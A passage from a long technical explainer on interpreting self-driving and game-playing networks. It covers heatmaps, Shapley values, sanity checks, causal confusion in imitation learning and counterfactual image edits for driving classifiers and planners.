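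Some of the regions that Kim and Canny removed may have mattered after all. In two consecutive frames from the VisualBackProp examples, the left lane marking disappears and the highlighting moves to the right one. A network that can use either marking might steer correctly when one is blanked out, so testing them one at a time could make both look irrelevant.

### Two reasons to brake

The problem is easiest to see in a car that brakes if there is a pedestrian or a red light. In this example both are present, and the output is 1 if the car brakes and 0 if it drives on.

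v(pedestrian and red light) = 1
v(pedestrian only) = 1
v(red light only) = 1
v(neither) = 0

Occlusion compares the braking output for the full scene with the output after one object is removed. Without the pedestrian, the car still brakes for the light, so the pedestrian's importance is 1 − 1 = 0. Without the light, it still brakes for the pedestrian, so the light's importance is also 0. The heatmap is blank, even though either object is enough to make the car brake. A gradient map can fail in the same way. If either object is enough to push the braking output to its maximum, a small change to one of them doesn't change the output.

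Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by trying every combination. They were invented to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. In this case the members are the pedestrian and the light, and the winnings are the decision to brake. Imagine adding the two to an empty street in either order. If the pedestrian comes first, she changes the output from 0 to 1 and the light adds nothing. If the light comes first, it makes the whole difference and she adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each gets one half. For n objects, the share of object i is

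φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other objects, and |S| is the number of objects in S. For the pedestrian, S is either empty or contains only the light, and each case has a weight of 1/2. Her share is therefore 1/2 · (1 − 0) + 1/2 · (1 − 1) = 1/2.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built on this idea with SHAP, a general method that gives each input feature an importance value for one prediction. They proved that only one method of explaining a prediction as a sum of such values has a certain set of desirable properties. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) lists the properties of Shapley values as efficiency, symmetry, uninformativeness and additivity. Efficiency and symmetry determine the shares in the braking example, because efficiency requires the shares to add up to the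 whole effect, which is 1, and symmetry requires equal shares for objects that play the same part.

Shapley values lose some information too. A badly designed car might brake only if a pedestrian and a red light are both present. Occlusion now gives each of them an importance of 1, because removing either one stops the braking. The Shapley value of each is still one half, so an engineer who received only the Shapley values could not tell the sensible car from the dangerous one. The four results listed above do distinguish them, so it is better to report all the combinations when there are only a few objects, but 20 objects have more than a million combinations.

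### Shapley values for objects in a scene

A driving image has far too many pixels for this calculation, but it may contain only a dozen objects. In *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, Goldshmidt (2025) therefore assigns Shapley values to whole objects. The method, PixelSHAP, is for models that give text answers to questions about images, and Goldshmidt proposes using it for autonomous driving. A separate model outlines the objects. PixelSHAP then hides different combinations of them and asks the model under study the same question each time. The value of a combination is the similarity between the new answer and the original, calculated from numerical representations of their meaning.

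To save time, PixelSHAP first hides one object at a time, then adds a sample of larger combinations. Goldshmidt reports that hiding single objects gives a 92 per cent correlation with exact Shapley values, a figure from earlier work on text. A high average could mislead in driving, as the two-cause example shows. When a scene contains two sufficient reasons to brake, hiding one object at a time misses both, and the result depends on whether the sample includes a combination that hides both.

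The test used everyday photographs, not driving scenes. For each photograph, the AI model GPT-4o wrote a question about one object and labeled that object as the one that mattered. PixelSHAP succeeded if it ranked the same object first.

| Model under study, or simple rule | Correct object ranked first (%) | Correct object in top three (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.5 | 89.2 | 28 |
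| GPT-4o | 60.6 | 87.7 | 53 |
| LLaMA 3.2 11B Vision | 52.7 | 86.7 | 74 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 49.8 | 83.3 | 17 |
| Always choose the most central object | 37.5 | 75.9 | 0 |
| Always choose the largest object | 22.7 | 61.1 | 0 |

PixelSHAP ranked the correct object first more often than the better of the simple rules, by 12 to 30 percentage points. An object's measured importance depends partly on the mask the researcher hides it with. A mask that follows the object's exact outline leaves a recognisable silhouette, and a rectangular mask covers parts of the neighbouring objects. The results in the table use a compromise, a rectangle with the neighbours' shapes cut out of it. With GPT-4o, PixelSHAP ranked the correct object first 60.6 per cent of the time using this mask, compared with 57.6 per cent using the exact outline and 53.2 per cent using the plain rectangle.

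These scores measure plausibility more than faithfulness. They reward a method for highlighting the object that a model ought to use. If the model reached the right answer from something else in the photograph, a faithful method would highlight that instead and score lower. An engineer could adapt PixelSHAP to a planner by replacing the similarity between answers with the distance between trajectories, but Goldshmidt reports no such experiment. The method takes 17 seconds or more per image, so it would suit later investigation better than use while driving.

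### A parked car or the edge of the road

A heatmap shows which parts of an image a model's output is sensitive to, given the kind of change that the method makes or assumes. It does not show what the model detected there or how it used that information. PilotNet's heatmaps of a residential street highlight the lower parts of parked cars. The network may have learned to recognise cars and keep clear of them, or it may have learned to follow the line where the asphalt ends, since the bottom of a row of parked cars makes such a line. The position of the highlighting fits the second explanation better. Bojarski and colleagues describe the cars as indicating the edge of the road, though they also write that PilotNet learned to "recognize relevant objects". A network that had learned only to follow the road edge might not steer around a car stopped in the middle of the lane.

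For this reason, *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) warns that a heatmap may not satisfy a developer working on the steering system. A bright patch on a parked car can appear whether the network is unsafe or needs no fixing.

NVIDIA's team encountered a fault of this kind in 2019. New versions of PilotNet kept improving in the simulator but became less stable on the road. The simulator replayed real recordings and warped each image to show roughly what the camera would have recorded from a slightly different position. The warping treated the world as flat, so it distorted anything upright, such as a lamp post. The amount of distortion indicated how far the simulated car had moved from the human driver's path, and the network had learned to steer by it because the training images contained the same distortions. A heatmap that highlighted a lamp post would have looked harmless, since a lamp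 post is a reasonable guide to the edge of a road. Some of the distortions were too subtle for people to see.

Bojarski and colleagues recommend heatmaps for finding hidden bugs, but they caught this one through odd behaviour. Networks that had learned only to stay in their lane were making perfect lane changes in the simulator, because some recordings of lane changes had slipped into the test and the networks were following the human's path. The team then designed a test. A person drove the same highway twice, once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right, and the network drove both recordings in the simulator. A network that steered by the road would stay in the centre both times. The score was

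score = 1/2 · | (y_L − y_avg)/h_L + (y_R − y_avg)/h_R | × 100%

Here y_L and y_R are the network's average distances from the lane centre in the two recordings, y_avg is the mean of the two, and h_L and h_R are the human's distances. If the human drove 1 metre to either side and the network drove half a metre to the same side each time, it would score 50 per cent. Many of the faulty networks scored more than that. The team retrained PilotNet to aim for the lane centre, as marked by people, instead of copying the human driver's path. The new networks scored below 5 per cent and drove very well on real roads.

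## The Breakout experiments: testing claims drawn from heatmaps

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into rows of bricks, and each brick disappears when hit. A player who knocks a narrow tunnel through the bricks can send the ball up behind them, where it clears the top rows. Neural networks trained to play the game by reinforcement learning, called agents, do this too. A popular explanation is that the agents have learned to aim at tunnels. Heatmaps seemed to support this explanation because they highlighted the gap in the bricks.

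Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, moved the tunnel to test whether the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. They used Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets a researcher set the position of every object and redraw the screen, which is much easier in a game than on a road. They reasoned that if the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, a tunnel should stay bright in the heatmap wherever it was.

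The brightness on the heatmap did not follow the tunnel when the researchers moved it. When they mirrored the bricks from left to right, the pattern of brightness around the tunnel changed, and it changed again when they also mirrored the ball and paddle. They then slid the bricks sideways in small steps, and the tunnel became dimmer as it moved left and brighter as it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they repeated the test with the ball and paddle at the far left, but the brightness still did not follow the tunnel. They concluded that the brightness depended heavily on the tunnel's position on the screen.

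The heatmap itself may have been faithful. A network that has mostly seen tunnels in one place could easily learn to respond to that place, in which case the mistake was a person's reading of the heatmap as a response to tunnels. The experiment also measured the heatmap's brightness and not where the ball went, so an agent that used other parts of the screen to aim at the moved tunnel would have produced the same result. The experiment therefore removes the heatmap's support for the popular explanation but does not prove the explanation false.

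### The score and the enemies in Amidar

The other two case studies use Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player covers a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The heatmaps often highlighted the score at the edge of the screen as brightly as the player's figure. Perhaps the agent was using the score to guide its route, since the game is deterministic and a given score usually corresponds to a given point in the game.

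Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and ran the first 1,000 steps of the game 50 times for each change. The agent earned less reward, usually because it died early, but the score stayed about as bright in the heatmaps. The table shows how closely the change in brightness followed the change in reward for heatmaps that mask whole objects and those that blur small patches. A value near 1 or −1 would mean that the two changes were closely related.

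| Change to the displayed score | Correlation, object maps | Correlation, blur maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.27 | −0.10 |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Fixed at a number from 0 to 200 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls at every step | 0.12 | −0.09 |

Gradient maps gave values between 0.26 and 0.29 for the three changes with a published figure. The main text describes all but one of the object-map correlations as statistically insignificant, but three of the four are significant according to the appendix's figures. All are weak, whether or not they are significant.

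The heatmap correctly highlighted the displayed score as something the agent's play depended on, which few people would have guessed. But the highlighting was about as bright when the agent was losing lives as when it was playing well, so nobody could have worked out from the heatmap how the agent used the score.

In the last case study, enemies seemed to become brighter in the heatmaps as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, however, object maps showed no consistent link between brightness and distance for the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer and farther away, the correlations shrank to between −0.06 and 0.04.

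The blur maps, which the paper covers in an appendix, are more instructive. In ordinary play, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when they were near, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32, so the watchers may have seen a real pattern. After the researchers moved the enemies by hand, only one of the five still showed a statistically significant link, and it was weak (−0.13). The original pattern was presumably produced by something else that tends to happen when enemies are close. There is less evidence about the other four enemies, because they were bright less often and the researchers had fewer frames to edit.

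### Forty-six claims and three experiments

Atrey and colleagues also reviewed a pool of 90 papers and found 11 that used heatmaps as evidence about a game-playing agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in total. All 46 claims treated the bright areas as the agent's focus of attention, and 40 also explained what the agent was doing. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

Many of the explanations attribute human thoughts and feelings to the agent. Yang and colleagues (2018) wrote that a racing agent "celebrates in advance" when the brightness moved from the cars to the counter showing how many were left to pass. Zahavy and colleagues (2016) wrote that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. It's hard to think of an experiment that could disprove that claim about the diver. Atrey and colleagues attribute such readings partly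 to the way people learn games, by sorting what they see into objects and guessing at causes. A person who sees a bright patch on the ball and another on the paddle tends to assume that the network has a concept of each and a plan that connects them.

Similar attention maps can also support different explanations. Nikulin and colleagues (2019) trained two versions of a Breakout agent, and in both the map highlighted the area where bricks had been cleared. They suggested that one version treated shooting through the tunnel as a good strategy. They speculated that the other had no concept of digging a tunnel and kept hitting wherever it had already managed to hit.

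To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues propose a fixed form:

{concept} is salient ⇒ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}

In this form, the Breakout claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. To test the claim, researchers change the game in a way that preserves the concept, such as moving the tunnel, and check whether the rest of the claim still holds. The same form works for self-driving cars. PilotNet's heatmaps highlight parked cars, so the claim would be that the network has learned to recognise cars and therefore steers around them. An engineer could refute this by showing that the network drives into a car placed in the middle of the lane in a simulator.

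The form requires a change to the game because the edits that produce heatmaps are usually too crude to test a concept. Breakout never shows a blurred circle over the ball, so the network did not learn to play from such a screen, and its output there may be a poor guide to how it normally plays. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes a related weakness in two standard ways of scoring heatmaps. One deletes pixels from the image, starting with the brightest in the heatmap, and the other inserts them in the same order into a blank or blurred image. Both record how the output changes. A good score shows that those pixels control the output across the edited images, but the network may not process those images through the same internal steps as the original. Moving the bricks in Toybox avoids most of this problem, though a tunnel in an unusual place may also be unfamiliar to the network.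 The next section covers edits that keep a street scene realistic.

### Scrambling the network

Some heatmaps have a more basic flaw, which is that they depend on the picture and hardly on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this flaw and tried them on networks that classify photographs, handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing.

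In the first test, they replaced a trained network's learned weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, until none were left. They also tried randomizing only one layer at a time. After each step, they redrew the heatmap and compared it with the original. A heatmap that explains what the network has learned should change a great deal when that learning is gone.

For the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. This network could only guess the labels of new pictures, so its heatmaps should look different from those of a network trained on the true labels.

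Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed the test because both changed when the network's weights were scrambled. Guided Backprop, which computes a gradient but discards negative values at each step back through the network, barely changed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop's map by Grad-CAM's, also barely changed. Guided Backprop was one of the two methods that Nie and Zhang had already criticised.

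Integrated Gradients adds up gradients over progressively stronger versions of the image, giving values that can be positive or negative. After the network's top layers were randomized, these signed values had almost no correlation with the original ones, but the outline of a bird in the photograph was still easy to see. A viewer could have mistaken the heatmap for a sensible explanation even though the network no longer worked.

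Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods with an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no network at all. The results looked strikingly similar. They explain why with a very small network that slides one 3 by 3 filter w over an image x, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient for the pixel in row i and column j is

∂y/∂x_ij = Σ_m Σ_n a_(i+m, j+n) · w_mn

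Here y is the network's output, m and n run from −1 to 1, and a is 1 where the filter's result is positive and 0 where it is not. In a plain area such as a clear sky, a has the same value at every neighbouring pixel, so the gradient is the same and the map is flat. At an edge, a switches between 0 and 1 and the gradient changes. This is true for almost any filter, including a random one. Edges also tend to be where the interesting objects are, so a viewer who expects the network to use a bird will see the bird's outline in the map and take it as confirmation.

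Yona and Greenfeld later challenged the tests themselves in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021). They point out that a picture of a digit contains nothing but the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, in which case similar heatmaps don't indicate a flaw in the method. They designed tasks in which the correct heatmap was known and would differ from a random network's. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the right answer. Guided Backprop now passed, highlighting the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the random one.

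Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems with the scrambling tests. A method that draws pure noise gets an excellent score because two noise images have little in common, so the tests favour plain gradients, which are noisy. Scrambling the upper layers also leaves much of the network's activity in place. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, for example, no change to the upper layers can make the lake affect the output, and a faithful heatmap should leave it dark both before and after scrambling. In their occlusion tests, Guided Backprop clearly outperformed the plain gradient, reversing the ranking from the scrambling tests. However, occlusion relies on unnatural images, so this doesn't settle which ranking is right.

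Researchers still use the tests, but more carefully. *Playing the network backward* (2026) runs the layer-by-layer version but drops one of the original similarity measures because of Binder and colleagues' objection. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats passing as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be useless for a given task. That seems right, because passing shows only that a heatmap depends on the network, which isn't enough to support a claim that an agent aims at tunnels.

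### The brake light on the dashboard

Even a faithful heatmap, read correctly, doesn't show whether the network has learned the right thing. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with two imagined cars that learn by copying a human driver. Car A's camera shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Car B has the same camera and network, but its dashboard is covered.

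In the recordings, the light almost perfectly indicates whether the driver is braking, so car A learns to brake when it is on. Car A does well on held-out recordings but fails on a real road, because it brakes only when the light is on, and the light comes on only after it brakes. Car B sees only the road, so it learns to respond to the pedestrian in front of it. De Haan and colleagues call car A's error causal misidentification, now usually called causal confusion.

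Two probabilities separate the shortcut from a real reason:

P(brake | light on) ≈ 1
P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake)

The first describes the recordings, where the light and the braking occur together. In the second, "do" means that somebody switches the light on by hand, which would not make the human driver brake more often than usual. Behaviour cloning learns from the first, but a car that drives itself needs the second.

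Extra information can make a policy worse. De Haan and colleagues produced this effect in three Atari games by printing the player's previous action on the screen as a small number. In Pong, the network that could see the number predicted the expert's moves in held-out recordings better than the network that could not, but it scored lower when it played. De Haan and colleagues also found this pattern in Wang and colleagues' earlier driving results from the video game GTA V. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that did not, but it averaged 2.94 interventions instead of 1.30 and 6.49 collisions instead of 3.38. Both measures varied widely between runs.

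A heatmap of car A would probably have a bright spot on the dashboard light, which would make an engineer suspicious, but it would not show that relying on the light is a mistake. If the network had correctly learned to brake for the brake lights of the car in front, the heatmap would also have a bright spot on a small red light. The engineer has to know already that the dashboard light is an effect of the car's own braking rather than a reason to brake, or find this out by covering the dashboard and letting the car drive.

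De Haan and colleagues automated this last step. Their method splits the input into n separate factors and trains one network to act on any subset of them, which gives 2ⁿ possible policies. It then tries out policies in the environment and uses the total rewards to estimate which factors help. In two simple control tasks it found the true causes after a few tens of attempts, and in Pong it recovered the performance lost to the printed number. The method needs the factors to be cleanly separated, which is difficult with camera images. It also has to try out bad policies, so for driving this would have to be done in a simulator.

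### Shortcuts in newer systems

Seven years later, causal confusion is still common. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a persistent problem in imitation learning and notes that each form has so far needed its own fix. A policy that receives the car's speed may learn that a stopped car stays stopped. A policy that receives earlier frames may learn to repeat its last action, which researchers call the copycat problem. The paper also cites a dissenting view that the real cause is the policy's own errors, which lead it into situations the human never recorded.

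*Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes a similar problem in driving, where the planner relies on the car's own speed and motion instead of the scene around it. A heatmap over the camera images might not show this at all, because the speed is a separate input and not part of any image. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists several remedies that designers have tried, including randomly withholding the car's past motion when training a planner called ChauffeurNet.

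Guo and colleagues add a case from robotics in which the shortcut is mathematically exact. A large model proposes an action b, and a small network learns to correct it from a human operator who takes over when things go wrong. If the operator's action is h, the correction to learn is h − b. Suppose the small network also receives b as an input. It can then make its own guess g at the operator's action and output g − b, and the robot carries out

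b + (g − b) = g

The large model's proposal cancels out, so the small network has to learn the whole task from a handful of examples. Guo and colleagues prove that the two learning problems are identical, so more data would not help. They fix this by withholding b. With this design and two hours of human data, a robot's success rate at plugging in a connector rose from 10 to 53.3 per cent.

Another approach uses people's eyes to indicate what should matter. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded where people looked during 1,160 minutes of Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving. Their training penalises a network when the activity in its last convolutional layer differs from the human gaze:

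loss = cloning error + λ · (activity map − gaze map)²

The number λ sets how much weight the gaze gets. In 15 games with the previous action printed on the screen, the method raised scores by an average of 27 per cent over plain behaviour cloning. In the driving simulator, it improved performance by about 8 per cent on both familiar and unfamiliar routes. Banayeeanzade and colleagues state that the method does not address the copycat problem.

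They also present the activity maps as explanations of the agent's decisions. In one example, the map covers a bicycle, the oncoming cars and the road the car is turning into. But training pushed the map to resemble human gaze, so it would look sensible to a human whether or not the later layers used those areas. The improved driving is some evidence that the later layers did use them. Removing the bicycle and checking whether the car still yields would be better evidence, but the study doesn't include this test.

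### Tests on current driving and robot models

Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, ran a removal test on five vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. They trained the models on videos of road accidents to choose between stopping, slowing and keeping speed. In the frames before the collision, they then masked the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object or a piece of background. People changed their decision mainly when the cause was masked. The models changed theirs about equally often in all three conditions. One model changed its decision in 45.7 per cent of cases when the cause was masked, 45.7 per cent when an irrelevant object was masked and 45.8 per cent when background was masked. Across all the models and training methods, masking the cause changed the decision at most 5 percentage points more often than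 masking an irrelevant object.

Heatmaps from two of these models supported the same conclusion. The area they highlighted and the object that caused the accident overlapped by only 8 to 20 per cent of their combined area. Some of the decision changes may be reactions to the mask itself, since a blanked-out patch of road is unusual. Such reactions would still be a fault in the model, and people did not show the same fault.

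For robots, *GRAF-VLA* (2026) compares heatmap methods for vision-language-action models by how well they predict the effect of an edit. It finds that raw attention averaged over all layers performs clearly worse than attention from the early layers alone. It also finds bright patches in parts of the image with little to see, and suggests that this type of network stores information about the whole image there, so a bright patch on an empty table may have nothing to do with the table. *GRAF-VLA* also scores the words of the instruction and the robot's joint readings, so it could expose a shortcut based on the robot's state, which an image heatmap would miss.

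*Embodied Interpretability* (2026) builds its heatmap by altering regions of the image and measuring how much the predicted action changes. When the researchers added noise to irrelevant regions, the heatmap stayed nearly the same, with a similarity of 0.995 (1 is identical), compared with 0.959 for an attention map. A third method, based on the size of the network's internal values, scored 0.999, but the robot's action changed more. Stability alone proves little, because an edge detector would also be very stable.

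### Heatmaps as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues still recommend heatmaps as an exploratory tool, and two of the three tested claims in their survey show how well that can work. Annasamy and Sycara (2019) made visualisations of a Ms. Pac-Man agent that suggested it was memorising positions instead of reacting to the maze. To test this, they placed an extra pellet next to a path the agent had followed in training. An agent that looked for pellets would have eaten it, but this one went past and continued with the moves it had learned. In a similar test in Space Invaders, they turned the triangle of enemy ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear them.

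Memorising a route is a major fault that the agent's score in the ordinary game would not have revealed. The heatmap led the researchers to suspect it, and the pellet test confirmed it. Robot models have shown a comparable fault. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked robot policies to pick up an object other than the one the scene usually called for, with both in view. All the policies mostly went for the usual object. The attention linked to the requested object's name could stay on the usual object, so an attention map would have been a useful warning in this case.

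Heatmaps could also help engineers decide which of many recorded drives to examine. *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) computes them for three end-to-end driving planners and reports that they contain a signal predictive of planning risk. Such a signal can be useful even if nobody can interpret the individual maps, because engineers can check it against the planner's later errors.

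## Edited street scenes: finding what would change a decision

A counterfactual image is an edited version of a street photograph, as close to the original as possible, for which the model makes a different decision. If the model stops at a red light and drives on when only the colour changes to green, then the colour was decisive, at least in that scene. A heatmap that highlights the traffic light does not show whether its colour mattered.

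Making such an image is hard because a program that looks for the smallest change in the pixels usually ends up with an adversarial example, a faint pattern that people can't see but that reverses the network's output. Browne and Swift (2020) point out in *Semantics and explanation* that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent but differ in what the change means to a person. The usual remedy is to search only among pictures that a generator, a network trained to make realistic images, can produce.

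### Searching through codes instead of pixels

Researchers at the car-parts company Valeo built two systems of this kind. In *STEEX* (2022), Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues explained a classifier that took in one still image and chose between "move forward" and "stop or slow down". Its training data were 20,000 street scenes labelled with the actions that each one allowed. The classifier produced a label and no trajectory, so its faults are now mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have kept developing the method. It works as follows:

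1. A segmentation network assigns every pixel to one of 20 classes, such as road, car or tree. This layout, S, stays fixed.
2. An encoder summarises the appearance of each class c as a code, a list of numbers z_c.
3. The generator G turns the layout and codes back into an image, and the classifier judges it.
4. An optimiser adjusts the codes slightly to reduce the loss below, then returns to step 3. It does this 100 times, and only the codes change.
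5. The generator draws the final image.

loss(z) = −log P(y | G(S, z)) + λ · Σ_c ‖z_c − z_c⁰‖²

The first part, the decision term, shrinks as the classifier gives a higher probability, P, to the target decision y, which here is "stop". The second, the distance term, grows as the codes move away from their original values, z_c⁰. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose, using invented probabilities and distances, that the classifier gives "stop" a probability of 2 per cent for the original scene, which makes the loss 3.9. Switching off a green light raises the probability to 90 per cent at a squared distance of 0.5, and repainting the whole road raises it to 99 per cent at a squared distance of 4. With λ at 0.3, the losses are about 0.26 and 1.21, so the search selects the change to the light because its loss is lower. Jacob and colleagues used this value of λ because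 it was the highest that still reversed more than 99.5 per cent of decisions on the training images. At higher values some decisions never changed, and at zero the pictures no longer looked natural.

### From "move forward" to "stop"

In the published examples that start from "move forward", the green traffic lights fade and the brake lights of the cars ahead come on. The texture of the road also changes slightly, which Jacob and colleagues suspect shows that the classifier had learned a spurious correlation. When the change goes the other way, red lights fade or green ones appear, and brake lights go out. In one picture, the lights of the car directly ahead change more than those of a car to the side, which suggests that the classifier relied mostly on the car in the same lane.

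When a traffic light and some brake lights change together, a viewer can't tell whether both changes were needed to alter the decision. Jacob and colleagues therefore added an option to change only the codes of chosen classes. The edited scenes revealed two faults that would be dangerous in a planner. In one scene, changing the traffic light was enough to produce "move forward" even though a stopped car still blocked the way. In others, green or red gleams on building fronts reversed the decision.

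### Moving the car ahead

Because STEEX keeps the layout fixed, it can't show whether the distance to another car mattered. It also has only one code for all the cars in a scene. Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *OCTET*, replaced the layout with 40 "blobs", ellipses that a generator learns to associate with parts of a scene without any labels. Each blob k has five numbers for its position, size, proportions and rotation (φ_k) and a longer list for its appearance (ψ_k). The search can also add or remove an object, because a blob whose size falls to zero or below disappears. The decision term works as before, but the distance term is now

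distance = Σ_k ( |φ_k − φ_k⁰| + |ψ_k − ψ_k⁰| )

The absolute values push the search toward changing a few things clearly instead of many things slightly. Under squares, the total penalty for ten changes of 0.1 is a tenth of the penalty for a single change of 1, whereas under absolute values the two are equal.

In one photograph, the car ahead seemed to have its brake lights on, but the classifier did not choose "stop". When Zemni and colleagues let the search change only that car, the decision became "stop" once the car was closer and its brake lights stood out more. When they let it change only other cars, a second vehicle with its brake lights on also changed the decision to "stop". They had not expected this and suggested investigating the classifier further.

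### Could people find a planted fault?

Zemni and colleagues then tested whether such images help people understand a model. They trained a classifier to predict whether the car could turn right, but deliberately made it so that cars on the left could also affect its answer. Forty volunteers familiar with deep learning each studied 16 images with the classifier's decisions, and half also saw an OCTET counterfactual for each image. All 40 then predicted the classifier's decisions on 12 new images without any help.

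| Group | Correct predictions | Mentioned "left" when describing the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With counterfactuals (20 people) | 70% | 65% |
| Without (20 people) | 52.5% | 0% |

The difference in predictions was statistically significant (p = 0.0028). Zemni and colleagues had chosen equal numbers of correct and incorrect "yes" and "no" decisions, so someone who only judged whether a right turn was possible would have been right about half the time. People who had not seen counterfactuals offered theories about yellow lines, lighting and parked cars. One person who had seen counterfactuals guessed at a possible cause of the fault, asking whether the researchers had mirrored the training images without changing the labels.

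The result is good evidence that the images helped, but it doesn't show that they helped more than other explanations would have, because the comparison group received no explanations. The form also asked directly about problems in the model, which few drivers or passengers would be looking for. Even with that prompt, seven of the 20 people shown counterfactuals did not mention the left side.

### Changes the generator makes by itself

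Both systems must rebuild a photograph from codes before they can edit it, and the rebuilt picture is never quite the same as the original. In OCTET, the classifier kept its original decision for 91.3 per cent of rebuilt images. For the rest, the decision changed before the search began. Zemni and colleagues had already raised this figure by penalising differences in the classifier's internal features between the original and rebuilt images. Without the penalty, the classifier kept its decision for only 73 per cent.

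STEEX has the same weakness. Its realism score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The rebuilt street scenes scored 56.3 and the finished counterfactuals 58.8, so nearly all the loss of realism came from rebuilding the image. A viewer should therefore compare the counterfactual with the rebuilt picture, which Jacob and colleagues print beside it, as well as with the photograph.

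Newer methods leave most of the photograph unchanged. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise step by step. At each step, it allows changes only where the classifier's gradient is largest and restores the original elsewhere. On driving scenes from the collection used to evaluate STEEX, it reversed every decision with an FID of 3.19. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that FID can be misleading when much of an image is unchanged, and that there are no known correct counterfactuals to compare with. *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* combines a diffusion model with separate codes for each object.

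### Many edits, one decision

A search returns one counterfactual, but a street scene may have dozens. Adding a pedestrian, changing the road markings or reducing visibility might also have changed the classifier's output to "stop". The distance term selects the closest edit, but which edit is closest depends on how the generator encodes the scene, so a different generator could produce a different one. Restricting the search to one object at a time helps if the engineer already suspects the right object.

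Zablocki (2025), in *Explaining vision-based driving models*, presents a more systematic method called GIFT. It generates counterfactuals for many photographs and uses a vision-language model to describe what changed in each. A language model then turns the descriptions into candidate reasons, such as "wet road" or "dense traffic in left lane". GIFT tests these candidates with new edits, such as adding or removing traffic in the left lane, and measures how much the classification changes on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. For the classifier with the planted fault, left-lane traffic had an effect of 47 per cent, according to the talk's closing slide. Zablocki reports a detection rate of 100 per cent with GIFT, compared with 65 per cent for OCTET's images. This is unsurprising, because GIFT's text names the left lane. The second round of edits is the more important gain, because it can reject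 a reason that only sounded plausible.

### Removing objects from crowded scenes

The Valeo systems search for an edit that reverses a decision. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, instead make the same kind of edit every time, removing one object, and measure how far the planned path moves. They tested Alpamayo 1, NVIDIA's vision-language-action model for driving, on 210 scenes from Boston and Singapore. From each recording they took the frame with the most visible objects. Software outlined each object, and an image generator replaced it with plausible background, which looks more natural than the grey squares and rectangles of earlier masking methods. This produced 3,062 pairs of original and edited images, about 15 per scene. (A later section covers the use of object removal to test a model's written reasons.)

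Alpamayo 1 generates several possible trajectories for each image. Panda and colleagues average them into one path, p̄, and compare the paths before and after the edit:

AD = (1/T) · Σ_t ‖p̄_t(edited) − p̄_t(original)‖
FD = ‖p̄_T(edited) − p̄_T(original)‖

AD is the average distance between the two paths over all T steps, and FD is the distance between their end points.

| Object removed | Number removed | Mean AD (m) | Mean FD (m) | Scenes in which it had the largest AD |
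|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.663 | 1.889 | 9 |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.540 | 1.454 | 0 |
| Truck | 183 | 0.505 | 1.419 | 30 |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.482 | 1.399 | 41 |
| Person | 604 | 0.458 | 1.318 | 48 |
| Bicycle | 28 | 0.399 | 1.022 | 1 |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.348 | 0.984 | 78 |

Some of these results are reassuring. Traffic lights take up little of the image but had more effect on average than cars. Among the 119 lights whose colour the software could identify, removing a red one moved the end of the path by 2.24 metres on average, compared with 0.67 metres for a green one.

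Other results are strange. Fire hydrants had a larger average effect than people, although there were only 17 hydrants. In one scene, the most influential object was something the software had labelled a tennis racket. In others, a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one stepping into the car's path, and a traffic light whose signal wasn't visible ranked above the car immediately ahead.

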